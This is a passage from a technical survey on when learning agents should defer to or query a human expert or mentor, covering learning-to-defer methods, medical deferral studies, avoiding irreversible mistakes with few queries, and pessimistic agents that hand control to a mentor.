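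An expert's raw error rate can understate the value of asking, because the agent may be able to correct the answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 3 degrees too high and have a squared error of 9.25, while the agent's own squared error is 4. The raw forecast looks useless, but subtracting 3 degrees reduces its squared error to 0.25. This is 3.75 lower than the agent's own error, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for a query is below 3.75. However, an agent that is still learning the correction will see large errors at first and may stop asking too soon.

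Every version of the rule requires the agent to estimate how well the expert would do. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that research on learning to defer generally assumes this information is available for training at no extra cost, but collecting it may require many queries.

### Asking as an action with a penalty

A reinforcement-learning agent can estimate the benefit of asking by trial and error. The designer adds "ask" to the list of actions. When the agent chooses it, the expert's action takes effect and the agent's reward falls by a penalty c. The agent then learns a Q-value for asking in the same way as for any other action:

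Q(s, ask) = expected return after the expert's action − c

The agent asks when this value is higher than the Q-value of every ordinary action. This is the learning-to-defer rule with long-run returns in place of single losses. The return includes later queries and their penalties, so the agent can account for future chances to ask.

Singi and colleagues trained agents that were penalized for each question, to compare them with HULA, their agent that asks when the variance of its return is high. Their expert always gave the best action, so without a penalty the agents would have learned to ask at every step. Training each one in the grid worlds with a visible state took about 70,000 expert calls. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 194 hours, or almost five working weeks. A designer who wants to try several penalties has to repeat this for each one.

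The penalty also gives the designer only indirect control over the number of queries. On the map with a shortcut between traps, Singi and colleagues could not find a penalty that led the agent to complete the task with two queries. They suggest that a high penalty distorts the original rewards and makes the task harder to learn.

Even with perfect learning, there may be some call budgets that no penalty would produce. Suppose that two well-placed calls would raise the agent's return by 3, and four would raise it by 10 because they would get the agent through the shortcut. Two calls are better than none only if the penalty per call is below 1.5, and better than four only if it is above 3.5, so no penalty makes two calls the best choice.

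An agent that can count on help may also take more risks. The penalty-based agent planned to take the shortcut with the expert's help, which was the right plan as long as the expert answered. If the expert were unavailable at deployment, the agent would end up between the traps with a policy that relied on the expert's answer.

### In defence of uncertainty triggers

HULA made no expert calls during training. A designer can also make it query more or less often by changing its variance threshold, without retraining the agent. Both are strong practical reasons to use an uncertainty trigger, especially when the expert is a person.

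The grid worlds favoured such a trigger, though, because the expert was perfect everywhere and could prevent any loss the agent would suffer by acting alone. With such an expert, the learning-to-defer rule no longer depends on the expert's ability. With a fallible or specialised expert, HULA would still ask for help where its own return varied most, whether or not the expert could help there.

An agent can use records of past expert decisions to estimate how well the expert does in each situation, without making live queries. Several medical studies take this approach because trying out treatments on patients to learn when to ask would be unethical.

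### Deferring before the harm appears

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) presents Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), a method for deciding when an existing treatment policy should hand a decision to a clinician. The policy may come from another hospital, and regulations may prevent anyone from adapting it to the new one. SLTD leaves the policy unchanged and learns only when to override it.

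The agent sees the full state, such as the patient's blood glucose level, but the transition rules can change over time. At each step, SLTD compares a plan where the existing policy acts now with one where the expert acts now, at a penalty c. Both plans then continue the same way, with the expert taking over at any later steps where SLTD would defer. The difference between them is therefore the value of deferring now instead of waiting at least one more step.

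The calculation has four stages:

1. SLTD uses records of the expert's decisions and their results to form a probability distribution over possible transition rules and rewards for each time step.
2. It draws K complete models from this distribution.
3. Starting at the last step and working backwards, it computes the value of both plans in each model.
4. It defers if the share of models in which deferring now is better, after subtracting c, exceeds a threshold τ.

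For example, if deferring is better in 7 out of 10 models and τ is 0.5, the expert takes over. The share of models does not reflect how much better or worse deferring is. Suppose waiting is better by 1 in nine models and worse by 100 in the tenth. Deferring would gain 9.1 on average, but the share is only 0.1, so SLTD would wait unless τ were very low.

A small synthetic problem shows why the timing of deferral matters. The agent moves through eight states over 15 steps. One state gives a reward of −5 and all the others give +1. In three of the earlier states, the existing policy chooses actions that make the bad state more likely, but the agent still receives +1 there. A version of SLTD that used only immediate rewards deferred in the bad state, too late to avoid it. The full method deferred in the earlier states.

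Joshi and colleagues also used a simulator of type 1 diabetes and records of 32,960 people with HIV. In the simulator, each patient's body gradually changed over 24 hours to respond like a different patient's. In the HIV data, the virus evolves in response to treatment. One HIV study was about when to switch to the second-line therapy that guidelines recommend, and the other was about a change of therapy for a different subtype of the virus. The table gives the average total reward, before subtracting the penalty for deferring, and the share of steps at which the expert acted.

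| Method | Synthetic | Diabetes | HIV, second-line therapy | HIV, subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLTD | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| SLTD, immediate rewards only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| SLTD, assuming fixed rules | 5.6 (100%) | 34.3 (100%) | 11.0 (63%) | 4.3 (32%) |
| Expert at every step | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Existing policy alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

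SLTD did better on all four problems than the existing policy and the two earlier learning-to-defer methods, which treat every decision separately. It also did better than the expert alone on three of the four. In the study of second-line therapy, the difference from the expert was within the margin of error. Looking ahead made almost no difference in the diabetes simulator, where the effects of a dose show up quickly.

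These results use the best settings that Joshi and colleagues found for each method. The HIV values are estimates from past records, since no patient received treatment under SLTD. SLTD also relied on the expert for a third to a half of all decisions.

Using several sampled models instead of one had little effect on the synthetic and diabetes results, but it raised the value from 9.3 to 14.8 in the study of second-line therapy. Model uncertainty therefore seems to have mattered more with real data. Joshi and colleagues broke down the variance of the outcome at the first deferral in two simulated examples, and model uncertainty accounted for only about 1% of it. An agent that asked only when its models disagreed might not have asked the expert at those points.

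The drawback of letting the rules change over time is that SLTD has to estimate a separate set for each step from a fraction of the data. In the first version of the work, *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021), a variant that assumed fixed rules did slightly better on a milder synthetic problem, with a total reward of 5.94 against SLTD's 5.85. In the same experiments, deferring later than SLTD chose to generally made the total reward more variable.

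### Departing from the expert only with good evidence

SLTD starts from a given policy and determines when to call the expert. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) presents ESRL, an agent that also learns from past records but follows the expert's usual practice by default. ESRL departs from that practice only if a statistical test supports switching to an action it estimates is better.

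The test starts from the assumption that the new action is no better than the expert's:

H₀: Q(s, new action) ≤ Q(s, expert's action)

ESRL draws a set of models that are consistent with the records. It uses half of them to choose the best action by vote and the other half to estimate the probability that H₀ is true. If this probability is below a level α, the agent takes the chosen action. Otherwise, it does what the expert would usually do.

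Suppose the new action is no better than the expert's in 20 out of 250 test models, so the estimated probability of H₀ is 8%. The agent overrides the expert if α is 0.1, but not if α is 0.05 or 0.01. The designer therefore sets the agent's risk aversion directly by choosing α, the chance of being wrong that they will accept when the agent overrides the expert.

The test requires the agent to show that it can do better than the expert, so the agent falls back on the expert when the evidence leaves it uncertain. If nearly all doctors follow the same guideline, the records contain few examples of other treatments. The sampled models' predictions for those treatments then differ, and the agent stays with the guideline. If doctors disagree, the records cover more alternatives, and the agent can depart from the majority more often.

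Like SLTD's threshold, the test does not depend on the size of the gain. An improvement of 0.01 that appears in every model passes at any α, while an average improvement of 10 with a 15% chance of a slight loss fails at α = 0.1. ESRL reads the expert's usual action from the records instead of querying the expert, so following the expert takes up nobody's time, but the agent cannot get a fresh opinion on an unusual case.

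Sonabend-W and colleagues compare the agent's policy with the one the same test would produce if the true model were known. They prove that the average shortfall shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of recorded episodes, for any α. The guarantee averages over the models the agent's prior allows, so it does not limit the harm to any one patient.

The first test of ESRL used a six-state problem in which a swimmer can take a small reward nearby or swim against the current for a much larger one. When the recorded policy was good but had hardly explored alternatives, ESRL did well because it stayed close to that policy. Most of the comparison methods failed, apart from simple imitation.

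The second experiment used 12,991 treatment histories of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent chose among 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses every four hours, and its reward depended on a standard score of organ failure. ESRL hardly ever departed from the doctors' choices and did not improve on them. A standard deep reinforcement-learning method that departed freely from those choices did far worse on the test data. ESRL's test prevented harmful changes, but the records did not contain enough information to justify beneficial ones.

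### Asking when progress stalls

An agent can also use its recent results to judge whether it needs help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) proposes SPARQ, an agent that asks during training when its performance drops by more than a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps. It can ask only if it has queries left in its budget and a cooldown period has passed since its last query.

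SPARQ would detect the lack of progress when a robot keeps failing to open a locked door, a case that HULA's variance trigger misses. But slow progress doesn't show that the expert can do better. The agent also detects a decline only after it has happened, so SPARQ offers little protection against a first serious mistake.

In the experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube whose position it could see exactly. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H compared SPARQ with agents that never asked, always asked, or asked at random times.

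| Agent | Success rate | Share of budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always asks | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| Asks at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ matched the success of constant querying with half the queries. An agent that asked at random also matched it, with slightly fewer queries and a slightly higher return than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the task being simple, with help about equally useful at many moments. They report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than the random agent, and they expect it to do better than that agent on harder tasks, but they did not test any.

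### Asking now in order to know more later

SLTD, ESRL and SPARQ all assume that the agent can see the state. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the expert may see information that the classifier cannot. But the learning-to-defer rule treats each case separately, so no state carries over from one decision to the next, and the system uses the expert's answer only for the current case.

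When a hidden state persists, one answer from an expert can help with many decisions. Suppose a patient has one of two subtypes of an illness, each with probability 0.5, and needs treatment at five visits. A general treatment gives a reward of 4 per visit. A targeted treatment gives 10 if it matches the subtype and −10 if it doesn't, so guessing the subtype gives 0 on average. The agent sees the results only after the last visit. Asking a specialist reveals the subtype but reduces the total reward by 15.

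Knowing the subtype lets the agent earn 10 instead of 4 at each visit, a gain of 6. An agent that considers only the current visit will never ask, because the query cost is 15. Over all five visits, however, the information is worth 30, so asking at the start gains 15 after the query cost. This net gain falls to 3 by the third visit, and at the fourth the agent would lose 3 by asking. Its uncertainty about the subtype is the same at every visit, so an uncertainty trigger with a fixed threshold gives the same decision at the first visit as at the last.

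An agent that plans with beliefs can include this benefit in the Q-value of asking:

Q(b, ask) = −c + Σ Pr(answer | b) × V(belief after the answer)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and this version assumes that asking takes no time. In the example, asking at the first visit is worth −15 + 50 = 35. Giving the general treatment once and asking at the second visit is worth 4 + 40 − 15 = 29, and never asking is worth 20.

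Sometimes waiting is better by the same calculation. If a free test will reveal the subtype before the second visit, the agent can give the general treatment once and then the right targeted treatment four times, for a total of 44. Asking the specialist at the start would still yield only 35.

When SLTD compares deferring now with deferring later, it accounts for how the expert's action will change the patient's condition, but not for the benefit of learning from which action the expert chose. The penalty-based agent in Singi and colleagues' partially observable grid world also lacked this benefit. Its network received only the current 5×5 view, so the agent could not remember an answer that would have told it where it was.

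An agent with memory could learn the full value of a query by treating asking as a penalised action, but it would have to make many queries during training and experience the later benefits of the answers. Planning with beliefs avoids those training queries if the agent already has a good model, but the computation is practical only for fairly small problems or with approximations. Lin and colleagues define the intervention advantage in terms of the agent's whole history, so it can include the later benefits of information. They note that researchers have not yet agreed on how to estimate or test it.

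## Avoiding irreversible mistakes with few queries

An agent that learns by trial and error when to ask for help must make some bad decisions alone before it can tell which decisions needed help. This is acceptable only if it can recover from them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of a trap, a mistake from which the agent cannot recover. In one environment, the first action earns a reward of 1 at every step, while the second moves the agent permanently to a state where it earns nothing. In another environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in and cannot find out by observation before it acts.

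However the agent chooses, it has at least a 50% chance of entering the trap in one of the two environments. In that environment, it loses about T/2 on average over T steps. More experience cannot help, because the agent can only learn which environment it is in by taking an action that may trap it. It needs either prior knowledge or outside help.

### Why ordinary regret guarantees do not apply

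Many learning algorithms are proven to have regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. These proofs rule out traps or ignore them. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that the environment resets after each episode. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, an agent adds no regret once it is in a trap where its actions make no difference.

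Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to learn in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

### Small risks over many rounds

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each round the agent sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ is the probability of getting through round t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs,

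μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through all T rounds. It never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

A risk of 1 in 10,000 per round grows to 1% over 100 rounds and 63% over 10,000. Keeping the total at 1% over 10,000 rounds requires a risk of about 1 in a million per round.

An average risk that approaches zero is therefore not enough. If the risk in each of T rounds is 1/√T, the average risk shrinks as T grows, but so does the chance of surviving every round. With 10,000 rounds, the risk is 1% per round, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

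Plaut and colleagues define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the agent's. They require total regret, not average regret, to approach zero as T grows. A regret of 0.05 means that the agent's chance of survival is about 95% of the mentor's. Low regret guarantees little if the mentor is careless. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 risk of not surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, and an agent with the same chance has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that those without one should perhaps not go ahead.

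### Why a few queries are not enough in general

Without further assumptions, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. The proof uses two possible actions and inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1, a range it divides into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. The safe action varies between sections without a pattern, so the agent can't use the mentor's answer about one section to find the safe action in another.

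With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and the agent guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. If the risk rises with a slope of 1, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of survival is then about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

The proof uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of rounds. Such a number always exists if the share of rounds with a query approaches zero. With too few sections, the agent could query in all of them. For example, an agent with 1,000 queries could cover 1,000 sections and make almost no mistakes. With too many sections, mistakes would carry too little risk. If there were a million, each wrong action would carry a risk of at most 1 in 2 million, so even an agent that was always wrong would survive 61% of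 the time.

### Acting only in familiar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's positive result depends on two main assumptions. They call the first local generalization. If π is the mentor's policy, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

An agent that copies the mentor's action from a similar input therefore adds only limited risk. For example, if the mentor ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, the 0.1 mm difference adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

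The impossibility example satisfies this assumption, so the mentor's behaviour must also follow a pattern the agent can learn. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class with finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class includes a policy for every possible assignment of two actions. The class of rules "operate if the spot is larger than c" has VC dimension 1, because no value of c leads to operating on the smaller of two spots but not the larger. The inputs also must not be too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class must instead have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement because this dimension is infinite even for the spot-size rule.

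Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a more general proof of the same result. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. Among its stored answers, it looks for those in which the mentor took the same action, and finds the one whose input is closest to the current input.
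3. If the distance is at most ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer.
4. In a small share of familiar rounds, chosen at random, it asks anyway. It then lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the added risk from each one to L × ε. When each input is a single number, the algorithm sets ε to 1/√T, and the number of mistakes is on the order of T^(1/4). With L = 1 and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the agent makes about 32 mistakes in a million rounds, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk, or 0.032 in total. In a hundred million rounds, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001, or 0.01 in total. The total added risk falls in a longer run, despite the additional mistakes, because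 the smaller ε makes the agent stricter about which inputs count as familiar.

By the same rough calculation, the agent queries the expert in 3.2% of rounds over a million rounds and 1% over a hundred million. The share falls much more slowly when each input consists of many numbers, because the agent needs far more stored answers to have one near every input. With n numbers per input, the share over T rounds is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+2)). For n = 10, that is 53% over a million rounds, and it reaches 10% only at 10²² rounds.

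The agent does not need to know L, but it must measure distances exactly and in a way that reflects danger. For example, if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the difference in size is the wrong measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains a major open problem.

An agent without a mentor can also use familiarity as a guide. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) lets the agent do nothing when an input looks unfamiliar. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore.

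### When actions decide what comes next

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. But in a task like driving, the agent's actions determine which situations come next, and the agent has to reach a destination as well as avoid crashes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the first paper's guarantee to Markov decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. In this setting, the agent sees the full state but never observes its rewards.

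Regret here compares a run by the mentor with a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. If the agent falls into Kosoy's trap at the first step and the mentor does not, the agent loses almost T. An agent that falls in early with probability δ has regret of about δT. If regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than T, δ must therefore approach zero as T grows. The ordinary guarantees do not require this.

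The algorithm stays the same. The proof applies local generalization to the transitions: if the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the next state has almost the same probabilities as it would if the mentor had chosen. Let r be the limit on the total added risk in the earlier problem. At each of the T steps, the agent loses at most r from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached. Its own worse actions cost at most another r over the whole run, so the regret is at most

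(T + 1) × r

For a state described by one number, r is on the order of T^(−1/4). The average shortfall is then about 3% of the maximum reward per step over a million steps, again ignoring constant factors. The agent approaches the mentor's performance but is not guaranteed to exceed it.

### Learning from what an advisor never does

Kosoy's agent can do better than its expert, whom she calls the advisor. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates, in which case it sees which action the advisor takes. The agent sees the state, and the advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

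- the advisor never takes an action that reduces the value obtainable in the long run, so they never enter a trap;
- they take the best long-run action with a probability greater than some ε, which can be small.

An advisor who picks at random among harmless actions can meet both conditions. Always delegating to such an advisor could earn the agent very little reward, but the agent can still learn from the advisor which actions are safe.

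The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing a possible environment and how the advisor would behave in it. It draws one hypothesis according to its current belief and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before taking each action the policy chooses, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, because it is safe under all of them. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor and updates its belief.

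In the two-action example, suppose the agent samples the hypothesis that the first action is the good one. Under the other hypothesis, the first action leads to the trap, so the advisor would never take it. The agent delegates and the advisor takes the first action, so the probability of the other hypothesis drops to zero and the agent needs no further help.

The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Otherwise, it might keep delegating because of remote possibilities. It may discard the true hypothesis, but with N hypotheses, the probability of this is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% when N = 10 and η = 0.001.

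Kosoy proved that the regret, as a share of the maximum possible return, is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor. The number of delegations is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, planning 16 times as far ahead halves the bound on regret and doubles the number of delegations. The distance-based algorithm would need about eight times as many queries for 16 times as many steps, even when each state is a single number.

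Kosoy's agent needs so little help because it starts with much more knowledge. Its list of hypotheses must be finite and include the true one, and the number of states must also be finite. The upper bound on regret also grows slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so it is more than 1,000 times higher for 1,000 hypotheses than for 10.

### Asking to be rescued

A person can undo some mistakes that an agent cannot, such as a robot arm pushing an object off a table. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, an agent that learns a classifier to estimate the probability that its current state is reversible. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks a person to reset the environment.

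At each reset, the person also identifies which states the agent has visited since the previous reset are irreversible. Every state after the first irreversible one is irreversible too, so the person only has to find the first. With binary search, this takes about 17 labels for a run of 100,000 states. The agent then values each irreversible state as if it would receive slightly less than the lowest possible reward there forever, which teaches it to avoid those states.

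Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks in which the agent could see the state.

| Task | Irreversible event | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | Every 500 steps | 3,260 |
| Moving a mug | Dropping it outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running robot | Flipping onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

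Earlier safe-learning methods needed a label for every state, which came to 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million for the running robot. On the mug and peg tasks, PAINT requested a reset about once every 25,000 steps and needed up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods. It requested resets less often as training went on.

PAINT saves the supervisor's time more than it prevents accidents, because the agent asks for help only after it has reached an irreversible state, such as when a mug is out of reach. In a maze task, the agent even benefited from moving at random after it judged that it was stuck, because this produced more examples of irreversible states. Xie and colleagues also warn that if the agent first meets irreversible states late in training, the classifier may fail to recognise them and greatly delay the next request for help.

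The theorem bounds the loss caused by classifier errors, but the bound is loose. If the estimates are wrong by up to δ, the bound is slightly more than 2δ/(1 − γ)² times the range of rewards. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1%, this is about 200 times the range, or twice the largest possible loss.

### When a safe and a deadly situation look the same

Suppose an agent has to cross a series of rope bridges that look identical, and 1 in 50 is rotten. A mentor who knows the bridges says "cross" at the sound ones and "turn back" at the rotten ones. At the first bridge the agent asks, and the mentor says "cross". The distance between the agent's observations of the first and second bridges is zero, so it crosses the second without asking. If it continues like this for 100 bridges, it has a 13% chance of avoiding every rotten one, while the mentor is never in danger.

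The local generalization step fails. The two bridges look identical, so the distance between them is zero, and local generalization requires the mentor's action at one to be exactly as safe at the other. No choice of ε can help. The limit on the number of mistakes also fails, because the agent's random queries will return both of the mentor's answers for the same input, and no policy based on the bridge's appearance can match both.

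The other two methods fail in similar ways. An agent using Kosoy's method would see the advisor cross in what appears to be the same state and conclude that crossing is safe there. If 2% of the states with a certain appearance are irreversible, PAINT's classifier will at best estimate a 98% chance that such a state is reversible, so the agent won't ask for a reset.

A mentor who sees only what the agent sees would restore the distance-based guarantee but make it less valuable, because that mentor can't tell the bridges apart either. If the mentor always crosses, they run the same 2% risk each time, and an agent that copies them has no regret even though it takes that risk too.

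*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that an agent loses reward from being unable to distinguish states only when those states require different actions. For example, if wading across the river is best whether or not the bridge is sound, the agent doesn't need to know the bridge's condition.

The agent could also measure the distance between whole histories instead of single observations, since something it saw on the way may distinguish the bridges. But every remembered number adds a dimension. Ten observations of five numbers each give n = 50, and it would then take about 10¹⁰² steps for the share of steps with a query to fall to 10%. A belief contains far fewer numbers, just one in the tiger problem, but the agent needs to know the rules of the environment to compute it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues list full visibility of the state among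 the assumptions that future work could relax.

Kosoy's earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), had already proved a guarantee that allows hidden state. Its agent delegates when the expected loss from acting alone, counted over the whole future, exceeds a threshold. This resembles the Bayes-risk rule, except that the threshold depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Over a horizon of t steps, the agent delegates at most on the order of t^(2/3) times, or about 10,000 times for a million steps. Later work on pessimistic agents also uses the whole history.

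The guarantee requires a much better advisor, who knows the true environment and the rewards. The best action must be the advisor's most likely choice, and the advisor must become more reliable as the horizon grows. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxes these requirements, but only for finite problems with a visible state.

An advisor who only avoids serious mistakes is not always enough. For example, a cook adds one of two spices at each of many steps and then bakes the dish, which can be done only once. The reward depends on how often the cook used the right spice. An advisor who knows when to bake but picks the spices at random never makes a serious mistake at any single step. But an agent that watches this advisor can't find out which spice is right until the dish is baked, when it is too late to change the spices.

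What the advisor knows limits how well the agent can do. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that if an action leads to a trap in some environments but is necessary in others, and the agent can't observe any difference beforehand, it can guarantee a good result only if its advisor knows which environment it is in. If the advisor has only well-calibrated beliefs about the environment, the agent can learn to do as well as the best policy based on those beliefs.

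## Pessimistic agents that hand control to a mentor

An agent that cannot recognise its current state can still use what it saw earlier. If a sign on the path warned that the next rope bridge was rotten, the agent can use its history to tell that bridge from a sound one that looks the same. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describe agents that base every decision on their whole history. These agents treat anything unprecedented as a possible disaster and let a mentor act when every option looks too risky.

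### Environments that depend on the whole history

In a history-based environment, the probabilities of the next observation and reward can depend on every earlier action, observation and reward. The environment doesn't need a fixed list of states, and the agent may never be able to return to an earlier situation. Every POMDP fits this description, because the history determines the belief, which determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward.

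For example, suppose the tiger agent's hearing accuracy is either 0.85 or 0.65, and it has heard one growl from the left. If the accuracy is 0.85, it will hear the next growl from the left with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If the accuracy is 0.65, the probability is 0.545. Both probabilities are conditioned on the history of observations, not on the tiger's location.

An agent that gives each possibility a weight of 0.5 predicts a growl from the left with probability 0.645, the average of the two probabilities. This weighted average of candidate environments is a Bayesian mixture. Each new observation changes the weights, as it does for the candidate models in the Bayes-risk rule.

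AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a mixture of all environments that a computer program could simulate. Simpler environments start with more weight, because each extra bit in an environment's description halves its starting weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best policy in this mixture. The main obstacle, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), is that AIXI is incomputable, meaning no program can work out its choices exactly.

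Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI might explore too little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a badly chosen prior, AIXI never learns to act optimally, even though its mixture includes the true environment. This can happen if the agent believes that trying anything new would lose it too much reward.

An agent that explores enough to avoid this problem runs into the traps that Kosoy warned about. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including any that would destroy it. Pessimistic agents therefore leave exploration to a mentor.

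### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a list of world models, which can be infinite, and a second list of models of how the mentor behaves. It updates the weights on both lists by Bayes' rule. Values are discounted returns multiplied by 1 − γ, so a constant reward of 0.6 has a value of 0.6. The designer sets the degree of pessimism β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

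1. It takes the most probable world models, in order, until their total weight exceeds β.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest value across these models. It selects the policy whose lowest value is highest, and calls that value Y.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights. X is the value of following that mentor model in that world.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example from the range 0 to 2.
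5. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent follows its own policy.

Suppose there are four world models and two plans.

| World model | Weight | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

On average, the new plan is worth 0.82 and the familiar one 0.60, so an ordinary Bayesian agent would choose the new plan. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers models A, B and C. Across these models, the lowest value is 0.10 for the new plan and 0.55 for the familiar one, so the agent prefers the familiar plan and Y is 0.55. With β = 0.85, it considers only A and B and prefers the new plan.

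The Bayes-risk rule would give model C 8% of the influence on the decision. Here, C alone determines the decision if it is in the set and has no influence otherwise.

Next, suppose β is 0.95 and the randomly drawn mentor model would earn 0.75 in the randomly drawn world. The agent asks if Z is below 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20, which has a 10% chance. If the mentor model would earn 0.55 or less, the agent would not ask. The chance of asking rises with the mentor's possible advantage. Because Z can be arbitrarily close to zero, even a small lasting advantage gives the agent some chance of asking and learning what the mentor does.

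### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of a query approaches zero. They assumed that the true environment and the mentor's policy are on the agent's lists, and that all true rewards are above some positive minimum.

The theorem does not indicate how long this takes. It also does not limit the total number of queries, only the probability of a query at each late step. For example, if the probability at step t were 1/t, the agent would make about 14 queries on average in its first million steps, but it would never stop asking altogether.

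The comparison with the mentor starts from whatever situation the agent has already reached, so it leaves out any loss from having entered a trap. Protection against traps requires a separate safety theorem.

### Avoiding what has never happened

The safety theorem concerns events that the agent can identify from its history and its latest action, such as "the agent opens the valve while the pressure gauge reads above 100". The theorem covers such an event if the agent's list contains every world model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and a program within similar limits could detect the event. The designer doesn't have to describe the event to the agent, or even think of it.

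The proof uses a second world model that matches the true environment until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as the event has not happened, both models predict every observation equally well, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights, and the second model never becomes implausible compared with the truth.

If β is high enough, the agent's pessimistic set always includes this second model. Any policy that causes the event at once then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent either finds a policy with a higher pessimistic value or, if there is none, has Y = 0 and hands the decision to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most

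(1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

where w is the initial weight of the true environment and c is the weight of the second model relative to it.

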